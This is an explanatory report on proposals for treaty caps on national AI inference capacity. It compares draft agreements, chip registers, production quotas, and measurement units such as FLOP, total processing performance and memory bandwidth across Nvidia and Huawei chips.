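# Treaty caps on national AI inference capacity

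## What is inference capacity, and why might a treaty limit it?

A country's inference capacity is the computing hardware available to it for running trained artificial intelligence (AI) models. A national cap would be a treaty limit on the total inference capacity a state may operate. No treaty now limits inference capacity, and the main regulatory thresholds for AI don't cover it either. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the European Union's AI Act, the United States' Executive Order 14110 (since revoked) and the United Kingdom's emerging code of practice for advanced AI. All three base their obligations on the computation used to train a model, not the computation used to run it.

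Some researchers doubt that limits on training are enough, because dangerous models may already exist, some models perform better when they run for longer, and some training methods consist largely of running a model. An argument against capping inference is that everything useful AI does also requires running models.

### Training, inference and the hardware they share

A language model consists mainly of its weights, a very large collection of numbers that determine the model's output for a given input. Training is the computation that produces or changes the weights. In pre-training, the first stage, the model predicts the next token (often a word or part of one) in existing text, and software adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs. The weights stay fixed, and the model generates its answer one token at a time, so longer answers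 take more computation.

A model's weights are a computer file that is easy to copy. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained a model with the help of machines supplied by outside contributors. Sending the 62-gigabyte weights to all the participating machines took 14 minutes on average. Anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware without repeating the training.

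FLOP is a count of arithmetic operations, and FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware performs them. A common approximation for a training run is six FLOP per weight per training token, which *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses for its estimates. Hardware that delivers 10¹⁸ FLOP/s needs about 116 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the training threshold above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that a treaty threshold could use either measure. A limit on training normally applies to the total FLOP of one run, whereas capacity is closer to a rate, which the owner of the hardware can sustain month after month.

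A country's inference capacity and training capacity are currently largely the same hardware, because most AI chips can do both jobs. *INTELLECT-2* describes a common arrangement in which the same machines alternate between generating text and updating weights. The chips that trained a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) can also run it. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that such a stock of chips could run "millions" of copies at once. Chips that can only perform inference would make a treaty much easier to write, but Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) lists them among the technologies that still need to be developed.

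### Why treaty proposals concentrate on training

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. The four that set numerical thresholds all include one for training FLOP. One of these four is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training runs above a critical size.

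Limits on training are appealing partly because very large training runs are few and hard to hide. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) estimate in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that the largest runs draw well above 100 megawatts, enough for around 80,000 households. Developers have started to split runs among several sites, which makes them easier to hide, but inference is even easier to disperse because separate copies of a model can answer separate requests without exchanging much data.

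Training compute also tracks capability, at least among the leading models. Mertens and colleagues analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, relating each model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning to its training compute, release period and developer. Greater training compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of the differences in performance at the frontier, but only 32 per cent across all 809 models. The compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score also fell by a factor of 50. A cap on training FLOP would therefore limit the most capable models of the day, while models permitted under the cap kept improving. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms for this reason. Most of the data from Mertens and colleagues also predate models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which have further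 weakened the link between training compute and capability.

A last attraction of limiting new training is that people can keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues present their draft as a way to allow this while stopping dangerous advances.

### When the dangerous model already exists

That bargain works only if the existing systems are safe enough to leave running. A ban on new training does not stop anyone from running a model whose weights they already have, whether they are the developer, a member of the public or a government that stole them.

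Scher and colleagues concede that once someone has trained a system that could cause catastrophe through inference, "governance must apply controls to both inference and training". They say the same of AI that could automate much of AI development, because faster progress in algorithms could make up for restrictions on hardware. Their framework concentrates on training, and they warn that controls on inference "would require more invasive measures". They conclude that states should stop before anyone trains such a system, but they do not propose a cap on inference capacity.

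Controls on inference would be more intrusive than controls on training because a forbidden frontier training run occupies thousands of chips for a long time, while a forbidden use of a finished model may take a few chips for an afternoon. Scher and Thiergart say that monitoring all copies of a deployed model is critical to many policy goals but difficult, because monitors have to know about every instance of inference.

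A cap would limit the scale at which a state can use AI. Kryś and colleagues observe that publishing a model's weights does not by itself spread its capabilities widely, because running the model at scale still takes specialised hardware that most actors cannot afford. A state with less hardware would likewise have to run fewer copies or run them more slowly. How much this improves safety depends on the harm. Attacking thousands of computer networks at once, or replacing a large research workforce, takes a great many copies. Extracting one set of instructions for a weapon takes almost no capacity, so no plausible national cap would prevent it.

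### More computation, better answers

The second doubt about training limits is that a finished model's abilities are not fixed. An operator can let it produce a longer chain of reasoning, use it to generate many answers and select the best, or have it search through alternative steps towards a solution. Each method uses more inference on the same task and leaves the weights unchanged. Ord's *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* describes this extra inference as one of two kinds of computation that developers have been scaling up since late 2024, along with reinforcement learning, a later stage of training.

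Ord's Forethought essay offers a rule of thumb for the exchange rate, counting in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective compute = pre-training compute + 0.7 × additional inference compute

Under the rule, using 10,000 times as much inference (four orders of magnitude) improves a model's performance about as much as increasing its pre-training compute by 2.8 orders of magnitude. With that much extra inference, a model pre-trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU threshold, should perform about as well as one pre-trained with 10²⁶·⁸ FLOP, well above it.

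The usual real example is DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi estimates that training it took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the EU threshold, and notes that it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. This is good evidence that a training threshold can miss a capable model, but weaker evidence for the exchange rate between training and inference compute. Because o1 also reasons at length before it answers, comparing the two models does not isolate the effect of inference.

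The exchange between training and inference also has limits. Ord notes that with many techniques, more computation eventually stops helping, and that the gains are greatest where someone can check a solution objectively, as in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, agrees in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* that when a model can solve a task by using more inference, adding inference is often more efficient than adding reinforcement learning. But further training can enable a model to solve tasks that it couldn't have solved with any amount of inference.

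In computer security, the gains from more inference can be uneven. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares AI agents on an offensive benchmark, Cybench, and a defensive one, BOTS v1, under different spending limits. Success on Cybench rose with the budget for each task, because the agents could explore for longer, run more commands and recover from mistakes. On BOTS v1, extra spending did not meaningfully improve results. The defensive comparison used a cut-off of $0.80 per attempt, which is far too small for a national ceiling to affect, so it does not show that scarce inference would favour defenders.

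A cap would limit a country's total inference but not how much it uses on a single task, which weakens this argument for a cap. Ord himself expects the early threat to come from someone who multiplies inference by a very large factor for a few important tasks, and a capped state could do that by diverting hardware from other uses. It could attempt fewer such tasks at once, but each could still receive as much computation as before, unless the cap were very low.

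### Inference inside training

Reinforcement learning makes training and inference harder to separate. The model attempts a batch of problems, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The updated model then attempts the next batch. Producing the attempts, which engineers call rollouts, is inference because it does not change the weights.

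In each round of the *INTELLECT-2* experiment, the model made 4,096 attempts (rollouts), 16 at each of 256 mathematics and coding problems, and its weights were then updated eight times. Inference used about 4.5 times as many FLOP as the updates, or about 82 per cent of the combined total. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which rollouts took from roughly 70 per cent to over 90 per cent of the time of a training step. In the paper's own smaller tests, the share was 49 per cent, and 58 per cent when the model wrote longer chains of reasoning.

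These last figures are shares of time, and they probably overstate the share of arithmetic, because chips doing inference have lower utilisation, meaning they deliver less of their theoretical arithmetic rate. The cost model in Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes a utilisation of 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning, against 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training. Inference is still a large part of this kind of training, whether measured by time or by arithmetic.

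Hardware that a treaty permits for inference can therefore help to train new models. Prime Intellect's contributors generated the attempts, or rollouts, on their own scattered machines while a central cluster updated the weights. A state could do the same, using a small cluster for the updates and a large stock of chips declared for inference to generate the rollouts. A treaty could count rollouts towards the FLOP of the training run, which would formally bring them under the limit. Inspectors would still have to tell rollouts from service to customers, and Gholipour and colleagues note that developers use the same inference software for both. A cap on total capacity does not depend on that distinction, because chips that are generating training data cannot be used for anything else at the same time.

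Inference can feed training in other ways too. A developer can run a model at great length, keep its best proofs or programs, and train a successor on them. Ord cites AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a precedent. Two copies played 25,000 games against each other, searching through thousands of positions before each move, and DeepMind then trained the program to reach similar judgements without the search. Repeating the cycle made it steadily stronger. Ord thinks a similar loop might produce very rapid progress in general AI models, though that remains conjecture. In a later essay, *How well does RL scale*, he argues that most of the gains from reinforcement learning come from teaching models to use longer reasoning. If so, a model trained this way also needs a lot of inference when it is in use. Epoch AI considers the data behind his scaling claims thin.

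### The case against limiting quantity

AI delivers its ordinary benefits, such as translations, medical summaries and software, through inference. Chips perform the same kind of arithmetic to write a fraudulent letter as an honest one, so a cap on hardware limits total use without separating harmful uses from beneficial ones. The operators and their government decide which uses to give up.

The government that the treaty is meant to restrain would decide how to divide the permitted chips, which is a more serious problem than lost efficiency. A state that wanted AI for cyberattacks or weapons research could give that work priority and leave hospitals, firms and private users to absorb the shortage. If harmful uses need only a small share of national capacity, a cap could sharply reduce harmless uses before it affected harmful ones.

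Training limits can target dangerous models more precisely than inference caps can. Ord describes existing thresholds as an attempt to regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". A regulator can tell whether a model exceeds the threshold when its training ends, and most models fall below it and need no further attention. If the threshold also counted inference, a model's status would depend on what each user did with it, which Ord considers a different and harder kind of rule. A national cap on inference capacity avoids this difficulty only because it ignores how the capacity is used.

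Some proposed rules are more targeted than a cap on hardware. Caparelli Piochi would have developers declare the largest reasoning budget that a user can set, test for dangerous capabilities at that budget, and keep logs of the model's reasoning in high-risk applications. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on inference and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. But Ansari rated none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, and a treaty between rival powers would have to deal with such states. Counting chips requires inspectors to know less about what each chip is doing, although they would still have to find the chips.

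## What do published proposals limit, and how close do they come to a national cap?

Published AI treaty proposals limit the speed of a single AI system, the size of a computing cluster, the chips a state may keep outside monitored buildings, or the output of chip factories. A brief search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found none that sets a numerical cap on the inference capacity of a country or the world. The search did not cover news reports or government papers, so such a proposal may exist.

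*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes international schemes as conceptual or in early negotiation, and finds that they depend on technology, such as meters built into chips, that does not yet work well enough for a treaty. Some schemes are mainly designs for institutions. Belfield, for example, proposes an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and a chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

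*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes disagreement about whether training thresholds should also count the computation used to improve a model after pre-training and to run it. The phrase "global compute cap" can mislead because it may mean only a training threshold that applies in every country.

### The speed of one AI system

The most explicit limit on inference comes from the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues for hard caps on both training and running AI, to stop it from becoming too powerful or operating too quickly. Under the chapter *How to not build AGI* (artificial general intelligence), countries that host AI systems would ban any output that took more than 10²⁷ FLOP in total, including training, and any system that produced outputs at a compute rate above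 10²⁰ FLOP/s. An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 990 trillion FLOP/s, so the rate limit corresponds to about 100,000 H100s.

What this limit covers depends on the definition of the inference compute rate in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*:

inference compute rate = computation used to produce the next output ÷ time between the two outputs

The computation includes every calculation that could have changed the output. If a model's input came from another AI model, the count also includes the computation that produced that input, and so on back to the last point where a human made a significant change. Training does not affect the rate because it adds the same amount to each output in the series.

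Under this definition, a thousand AI agents that act on one another's messages form one system, so the limit applies to their combined computation. Copies of a model that answer unrelated questions count as separate systems. Suppose 100,000 people are each holding a separate conversation with a model, and each answer uses 10¹⁷ FLOP and takes ten seconds. Each conversation counts separately and runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a ten-thousandth of the limit, even though together they occupy about a million H100s, ten times the number that corresponds to the limit.

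For a model that runs at a steady rate, the *Appendixes* also offer the shortcut of using the total speed of the cluster it runs on. In a large data centre with many customers, this is much stricter than the definition because it adds together the speeds of unrelated conversations. A treaty would have to choose between the two. Even under the stricter rule, an operator could divide the conversations among ten clusters and stay within the limit in each.

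Aguirre wants to prevent a runaway process in which AI becomes far more capable than people and escapes their control. He treats computation as an imperfect proxy for capability and risk, but one that inspectors can measure. He chose an initial training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, which was more than developers had used to train any model when he wrote. He does not derive the 10²⁰ FLOP/s limit separately, but hardware running at that rate would reach the training limit in about four months.

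He concedes that a compute limit is "a somewhat blunt tool" and that, unless it is quite low, it probably won't prevent AGI powerful enough to cause serious disruption. A fixed limit also becomes less restrictive as algorithms become more efficient. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a system limited to 10²⁰ FLOP/s could do after three years what would have required about 16 times as much computing power at the start. His plan would let an international agency lower the limits as algorithms improve, or raise them if AI proves safe.

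### Clusters and data centres

*Keep the Future Human* also proposes two rules with a threshold of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Operators would have to report the computation behind any model that runs faster than this. Any cluster with that much capacity and fast connections between its chips would need regular permission from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chips. The governor would receive data on how much the chips were computing and could stop them by withholding permission. Aguirre equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s, or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, worth some $5 million. The B200 figure appears to assume less precise arithmetic than the H100 figure, so it exaggerates the difference between the two chips.

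*A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) has lower limits. Aguirre describes it as a more centralised plan that would channel all frontier AI development through a single international body. In their comparison of treaty proposals, Koopmanschap and Barten list its ceiling on processing speed as 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, with licensing from 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but they do not say whether the ceiling applies to a model or a data centre. It can hardly apply to a whole country, since 10¹⁹ FLOP/s is only about the combined speed of 10,000 H100s.

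The plan's speed limit may be intended to prevent forbidden training as much as to limit the use of finished models. This is an inference from the numbers. The plan would ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, as Aguirre would, and hardware limited to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would need more than three years to complete such a run.

The table converts each limit into H100s at 990 TFLOP/s.

| Limit | H100s (approx.) | What it applies to |
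|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP/s, Keep the Future Human | 100,000 | Ban on faster outputs from one AI system |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, *A Narrow Path* | 10,000 | Ban on higher processing speed (model or data centre unclear) |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, Keep the Future Human | 1,000 | Reporting for a model; permission for a linked cluster |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, *A Narrow Path* | 100 | Licensing of processing speed (model or data centre unclear) |
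| 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, Scher and colleagues | 16 | Largest cluster allowed outside monitored facilities |

Proposals can attach different consequences to the same threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* mentions 10²⁰ FLOP/s as a cluster capacity above which regulatory proposals often call for closer scrutiny. Aguirre would make it illegal to run a system that reaches that threshold.

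In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expect that an agreement might restrict the "form, size, quantity, and location" of large computing facilities, for example by capping each data centre's computing capacity or limiting its networking. They suggest no numbers, because their purpose is to work out how states could detect violations.

A limit on the size of each system or facility does not cap the national total, because a country can build more of them. If a treaty allows 100,000 H100s per data centre, a country with ten full data centres has a million H100s and can double that by building ten more. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If each were as fast as an H100, together they could run about 200 systems at Aguirre's limit.

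Copies of a model can work independently, so a limit on the size of each connected system would do little to restrain a state that wanted to run a million ordinary copies. The limit would matter more for a task that needs one very large, closely connected system.

Wasil and colleagues include the number of facilities in their list as well as their size. A treaty that limited both would cap the total number of H100s in a country's large facilities. For example, a country allowed 50 sites of at most 100,000 H100s each could have no more than 5 million H100s in those sites. Smaller sites would not count toward the total, so the definition of a large facility would matter. Neither Wasil and colleagues nor Aguirre proposes a number of sites for each country.

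### Chips outside monitored facilities

Scher and colleagues set the smallest hardware limit, but it is a threshold for monitoring. A state would have to place any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a facility that it has declared to an international technical body and that inspectors can enter. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if they work together on a task, or if the machines holding them can exchange more than 25 gigabits a second. Three servers with eight H100s each in one building would therefore need monitoring.

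The threshold of 16 H100s was chosen partly to fit the draft's limits on training. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP. Running 8-bit arithmetic at half their theoretical rate, 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. The threshold was also chosen because it would affect few private individuals, since 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and because a lower one would require inspectors to find still smaller clusters.

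Research is possible below that size. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that limiting each developer to eight H100s would have prevented only about half of the algorithmic improvements in the catalogue it examines. This supports Scher and colleagues' decision to restrict AI research by law as well, since developers could otherwise make considerable progress on small, unmonitored clusters.

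Their draft sets no ceiling on inference inside the declared facilities. Operators could keep running existing models on any number of chips, as long as inspectors could confirm that they were not using the chips for forbidden training. This is meant to preserve access to current AI and give states an incentive to join. The authors also judged that the AI systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to advance the creation of superintelligence much through inference alone, but they expect monitoring to become harder as models improve.

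By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using these models, so their draft would instead ban further training of them above 10²³ FLOP.

Several provisions could still reduce a country's usable inference capacity. The technical body could order that chips run more slowly, or restrict the connections between them, to help inspectors distinguish inference from training. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose activity inspectors could not verify. The body could also require a state to gather its chips into fewer sites. These powers are for verification, and a country that satisfied the inspectors could keep adding chips.

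### The production of new chips

Another approach is to limit the supply of AI chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that authorities cap the output of high-performance AI chips, and that chip-producing countries or blocs allocate quotas to their own manufacturers under an international agreement. The paper compares this to annual US quotas for manufacturing controlled drugs and to OPEC's coordination of oil production.

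The proposal gives no figure for the ceiling. Its stated reasons are that fewer chips would leave less hardware for unmonitored training runs, and that slower growth would give regulators time to develop safety tests and other controls. Governments could change the quotas in response to new risks, demand or existing stockpiles.

Scher and colleagues include a similar power, which is the closest these proposals come to a global total. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, could limit the total number of AI chips produced each year if both members agreed. The limit would leave room to replace ageing chips and for "modest expansion for approved applications", but the draft contains no number and does not oblige the council to set one. Scher and colleagues worry about what they call breakout, in which a state with a large stockpile of chips withdraws from the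 agreement and builds superintelligence before others have time to stop it.

A production limit affects inference capacity indirectly and after a delay, because capacity depends on all the chips in use, including those made before the limit. The delay can be long if production has been growing quickly. As an invented example, suppose chips last five years and factories made 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 million of them in the past five years, so 20 million are in use. Scher and colleagues put the typical life of an actual AI chip at only a few years.

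In this example, a treaty now holds production at 4 million chips a year, less than half of the latest figure. In the first year, 4 million chips arrive and only the oldest 1 million retire, so the stock rises to 23 million. It reaches 25 million in the second year and 26 million in the third. The large recent batches then begin to retire, and the stock falls to 25 million in the fourth year and 20 million in the fifth. That is as many chips as there were at the start, even though the treaty cut production by more than half. The stock stays at 20 million because in the long run it equals annual production multiplied by the life of a chip.

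Scher and colleagues discuss a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring the factories proved infeasible. Even with a ban, the stock in the example would take five years to disappear, with 14 million chips still in use after three. Destroying existing chips would be faster. Scher and colleagues prefer to allow production and monitor the chips, because they think this is feasible and would preserve the value of permitted uses.

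Counting chips also misses improvements in their speed. If the replacement chips in the example were twice as fast, the final 20 million would have the capacity of 40 million old chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues partly deals with this by restricting research on faster or more efficient AI chips and on better ways to make them. A treaty without such restrictions would have to limit production by computing capacity, or keep lowering the number of chips allowed.

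A limit on production also does not determine where the chips go. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, so a quota on its factories would be a poor guide to how many chips Taiwan itself could run. Even if world output were fixed, a rich country could increase its capacity by outbidding others for chips.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes export controls with quotas for individual buyers, set with safety, geopolitics and development in mind. The United States' AI Diffusion Rule of 2025, since rescinded, included country quotas on exports. Such quotas could eventually limit an importing country's capacity, but they would not bind a country that makes its own chips unless the treaty also limited how many of those chips it could keep.

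### Turning the existing proposals into a national cap

The draft by Scher and colleagues would already provide much of the information that a national cap requires. Each state would have 120 days to register the location, type and quantity of the chips in its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, and would update the register at least every 90 days. States would also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and the technical body would have to approve the transfer. Adding up the entries would give each country's declared capacity.

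The agreement has no article that sets a maximum for that sum. With one, the technical body could refuse transfers that would take a country over its maximum. The maximum would have to allow for unregistered small clusters, because a thousand clusters of 16 H100-equivalents have the same total capacity as one data centre with 16,000. Scher and colleagues have little reason to add such an article, since they regard the supervised use of older models as a benefit of the agreement.

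Aguirre's plan would produce similar information by having the organisations that control the chips report the total computation performed on them to a national agency and, later, to an international one. *Keep the Future Human* also describes hardware that performs only a licensed amount of inference and then needs a new licence. If one authority issued all the licences in a country, it could limit national use by issuing fewer. But Aguirre intends the licences to control particular users and systems, and does not propose a national allowance.

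A cap on total licensed computation would differ in kind from a cap on total registered chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* makes this distinction for individual researchers and developers. A "FLOP cap" limits how many operations they may perform in a period, after which the allowance can reset, while a "hardware cap" limits the computing capacity available to them.

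A treaty could cap either the hardware a country owns or the FLOP it uses each year. An allowance of 10²⁸ FLOP a year equals the output of about 320,000 H100s running constantly at their theoretical maximum. A hardware cap of 320,000 H100s would stop the country from owning more, while a FLOP cap would let it own a million and leave most of them idle, or run them all for about four months and then stop. If the country left the treaty, it could start using the idle chips that day. Scher and colleagues want their production limit to reduce this danger.

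## In what unit could a national cap be measured?

Existing proposals mostly state their limits as arithmetic rates, such as 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or as numbers of H100-equivalents, which also measure arithmetic rate. An arithmetic rate alone would be a poor unit for a national cap, because a chip running a model often spends more time fetching data from its memory than calculating. A cap on both arithmetic and memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip moves data between its memory and its calculating circuits) would work better, and states could calculate both totals from a register of chips. Electrical power is more useful for checking that register than as a unit for the cap. Tokens would be the least reliable unit, although they are closest to what people want from AI.

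### Chips and arithmetic

Counting chips is the simplest method. Manufacturers and data-centre operators already keep such counts, and inspectors can repeat them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* includes the total number of AI chips in use in its list of what states could verify. But this method counts a weak chip the same as a strong one. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, about four times as many. In H100-equivalents, the forecast is 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, about 26 times as many.

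Epoch AI converts a chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its arithmetic rate by the H100's. Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, so both rates must use the same number format. The H100 reaches 990 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP/s) with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 TFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. Total processing performance (TPP), the measure in US export controls, adjusts for number format by multiplying the rate in TFLOP/s by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 in either format.

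US regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, already require companies applying for a licence to export AI chips to state the total TPP of each item. A treaty body could add up a national total in the same way, using manufacturers' specifications and testing a sample of chips to confirm them.

With newer chips, the result depends on the number format. Nvidia lists its current data-centre chip, Rubin, at 4,000 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 17,500 with 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 64,000 or 140,000, and it counts as four H100s or almost nine. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* lists Nvidia's previous-generation chip at 4,500 TFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers and 13,500 with 4-bit numbers. If a treaty counted only 8-bit arithmetic, an operator could switch to 4-bit numbers and triple the chip's arithmetic without using more of the national allowance. Counting each chip at its highest TPP would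 close this loophole.

The treaty would also have to exclude "sparse" ratings, which assume software can skip some of the calculations. Nvidia gives Rubin a sparse 4-bit rating of 50,000 TFLOP/s, compared with 35,000 without skipping.

Theoretical rates overstate what chips achieve, though perhaps by similar amounts for different chips. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, report tests in which H100s reached 70 to 75 per cent of their theoretical 16-bit rate. They estimate that the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, reaches about 80 per cent of its own. These figures cover only arithmetic, which is just part of the work of inference.

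The United States has already had to abandon one arithmetic unit, "composite theoretical performance", which its export controls used to rate computers until 2006. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the formula had failed to keep up with changes in computer design. It gave similar ratings to systems built from cheap, widely available processors and to specialised machines that mattered more for national security. A treaty would need a procedure for revising its formula, or it could have the same problem and no agreed way to fix it.

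### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference has two stages that make different demands on a chip. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the prompt. It can handle all the tokens together, so the chip fetches each weight from memory once and uses it in calculations for thousands of tokens. This usually makes arithmetic the bottleneck.

In the second stage, decode, the model generates its answer. For every new token, the chip has to fetch the weights again, along with a stored record of the conversation so far. It does little arithmetic with each piece of data, so memory bandwidth usually limits the speed.

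Huawei sells a different chip for each stage, both built around the same calculating circuits. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech to Huawei's customers, Xu (2025) presented the Ascend 950PR as a chip for prefill and the Ascend 950DT as a chip for decode and training. The 950PR went into mass production in early 2026, and Huawei scheduled the 950DT for the last quarter of that year. The table compares them with two Nvidia chips.

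| Chip | 8-bit arithmetic (TFLOP/s) | H100-equivalents | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 1 | 80 | 3.3 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 17,500 | 8.8 | 288 | 19.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 0.5 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 0.5 | 144 | 4.0 |

The two Huawei chips count equally in H100-equivalents or TPP, but they perform differently. Suppose each runs a model with 100 billion one-byte weights, all of which are used for every token. Each token takes about two operations per weight, or 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Reading a 10,000-token prompt therefore takes 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or two seconds on either chip at its theoretical rate.

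To write each new token, however, the chip has to fetch 100 GB of weights, which takes the 950DT 25 milliseconds and the 950PR 62.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic for that token takes only 0.2 milliseconds, so the chip can fetch the weights once and use them to write a token for each of many users. With 50 users, the arithmetic takes 10 milliseconds, still less than fetching the weights. The 950DT then writes 50 tokens every 25 milliseconds, or 2,000 a second, and the 950PR writes 800 a second.

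If every user wanted 40 tokens a second, one 950DT could serve all 50 users. Each user would get only 16 tokens a second from one 950PR, which could not serve anyone at the speed they wanted, so the operator would have to spread the model over about three 950PRs.

This calculation leaves out stored conversations and the delays in a real system. With more than about 300 users per chip, arithmetic would become the bottleneck for both chips and the gap would close. But each user's conversation also takes up memory and bandwidth. After loading the weights, the 950DT has 44 GB left for conversations and the 950PR has 28 GB. The product customers receive may have less. TrendForce, a market research firm, relays a report that the first card built on the 950PR has 112 GB of memory and 1.4 TB/s of bandwidth.

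The choice of unit matters even more when comparing Nvidia's chips with Huawei's. A Rubin has 17.5 times the arithmetic rate of a 950DT but only 4.8 times its memory bandwidth. A cap of one million H100-equivalents, measured by arithmetic rate, would allow a country about 113,000 Rubins or almost two million 950DTs. The 950DTs would have about 3.6 times as much total memory bandwidth as the Rubins.

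Their advantage in actual output would probably be smaller. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, compare the 950DT with Nvidia's GB300, from the generation before Rubin. By their figures, the GB300 has about twice the 950DT's memory capacity and bandwidth and five times its arithmetic capacity, but delivers only 2.9 to 3.3 times as many tokens. The token figures come from a model of the hardware, not from tests of working 950DTs.

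On those estimates, a cap on arithmetic would allow five 950DTs for each GB300, and the five together would produce 1.5 to 1.7 times as many tokens as the GB300. A cap on bandwidth would allow only two 950DTs, which together would produce 0.6 to 0.7 times as many tokens as the GB300. A cap on arithmetic would therefore favour a country that uses Huawei chips, while a cap on bandwidth would favour one that uses Nvidia chips.

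### Adding memory to the unit

Memory capacity determines which models a chip can hold and how many conversations it can keep ready, but not how fast it can work. Capacity is easy to check because manufacturers publish it and inspectors can examine the memory inside a sample of chips.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty now includes such a measure. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes how someone could train a model in secret on thousands of small clusters, each just below the draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. MIRI therefore added a second threshold of 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The draft now requires monitoring of any cluster that exceeds either threshold.

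Under the arithmetic threshold alone, an owner could keep 31 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs in an unmonitored cluster. Adding the memory threshold reduces that to eight. It changes nothing for Rubins, because two of them already exceed the arithmetic threshold.

MIRI wanted to make secret training harder, and it estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost. For a cap on inference, adding memory bandwidth would be more useful, because it limits how quickly chips can generate answers. US export rules already use both processing performance and bandwidth. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) allows case-by-case review of exports to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s.

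Most AI chips store model weights in a type of memory called DRAM. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the BIS rule counts the bandwidth between the chip and this memory. A treaty would need a broader definition, because this one would miss chips that store weights in memory built into the processor.

A national cap could set both limits at the equivalent of one million H100s, or 1.98 × 10²¹ FLOP/s of 8-bit arithmetic and 3.3 million TB/s of bandwidth. A country that used Rubins would reach the arithmetic limit first, at about 113,000 chips. A country that used 950DTs would reach the bandwidth limit first, at about 825,000 chips, whereas an arithmetic cap alone would allow nearly two million. The two countries' capacities would still differ, but neither could gain a large advantage by choosing chips that are strong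 only in a quantity the treaty does not limit.

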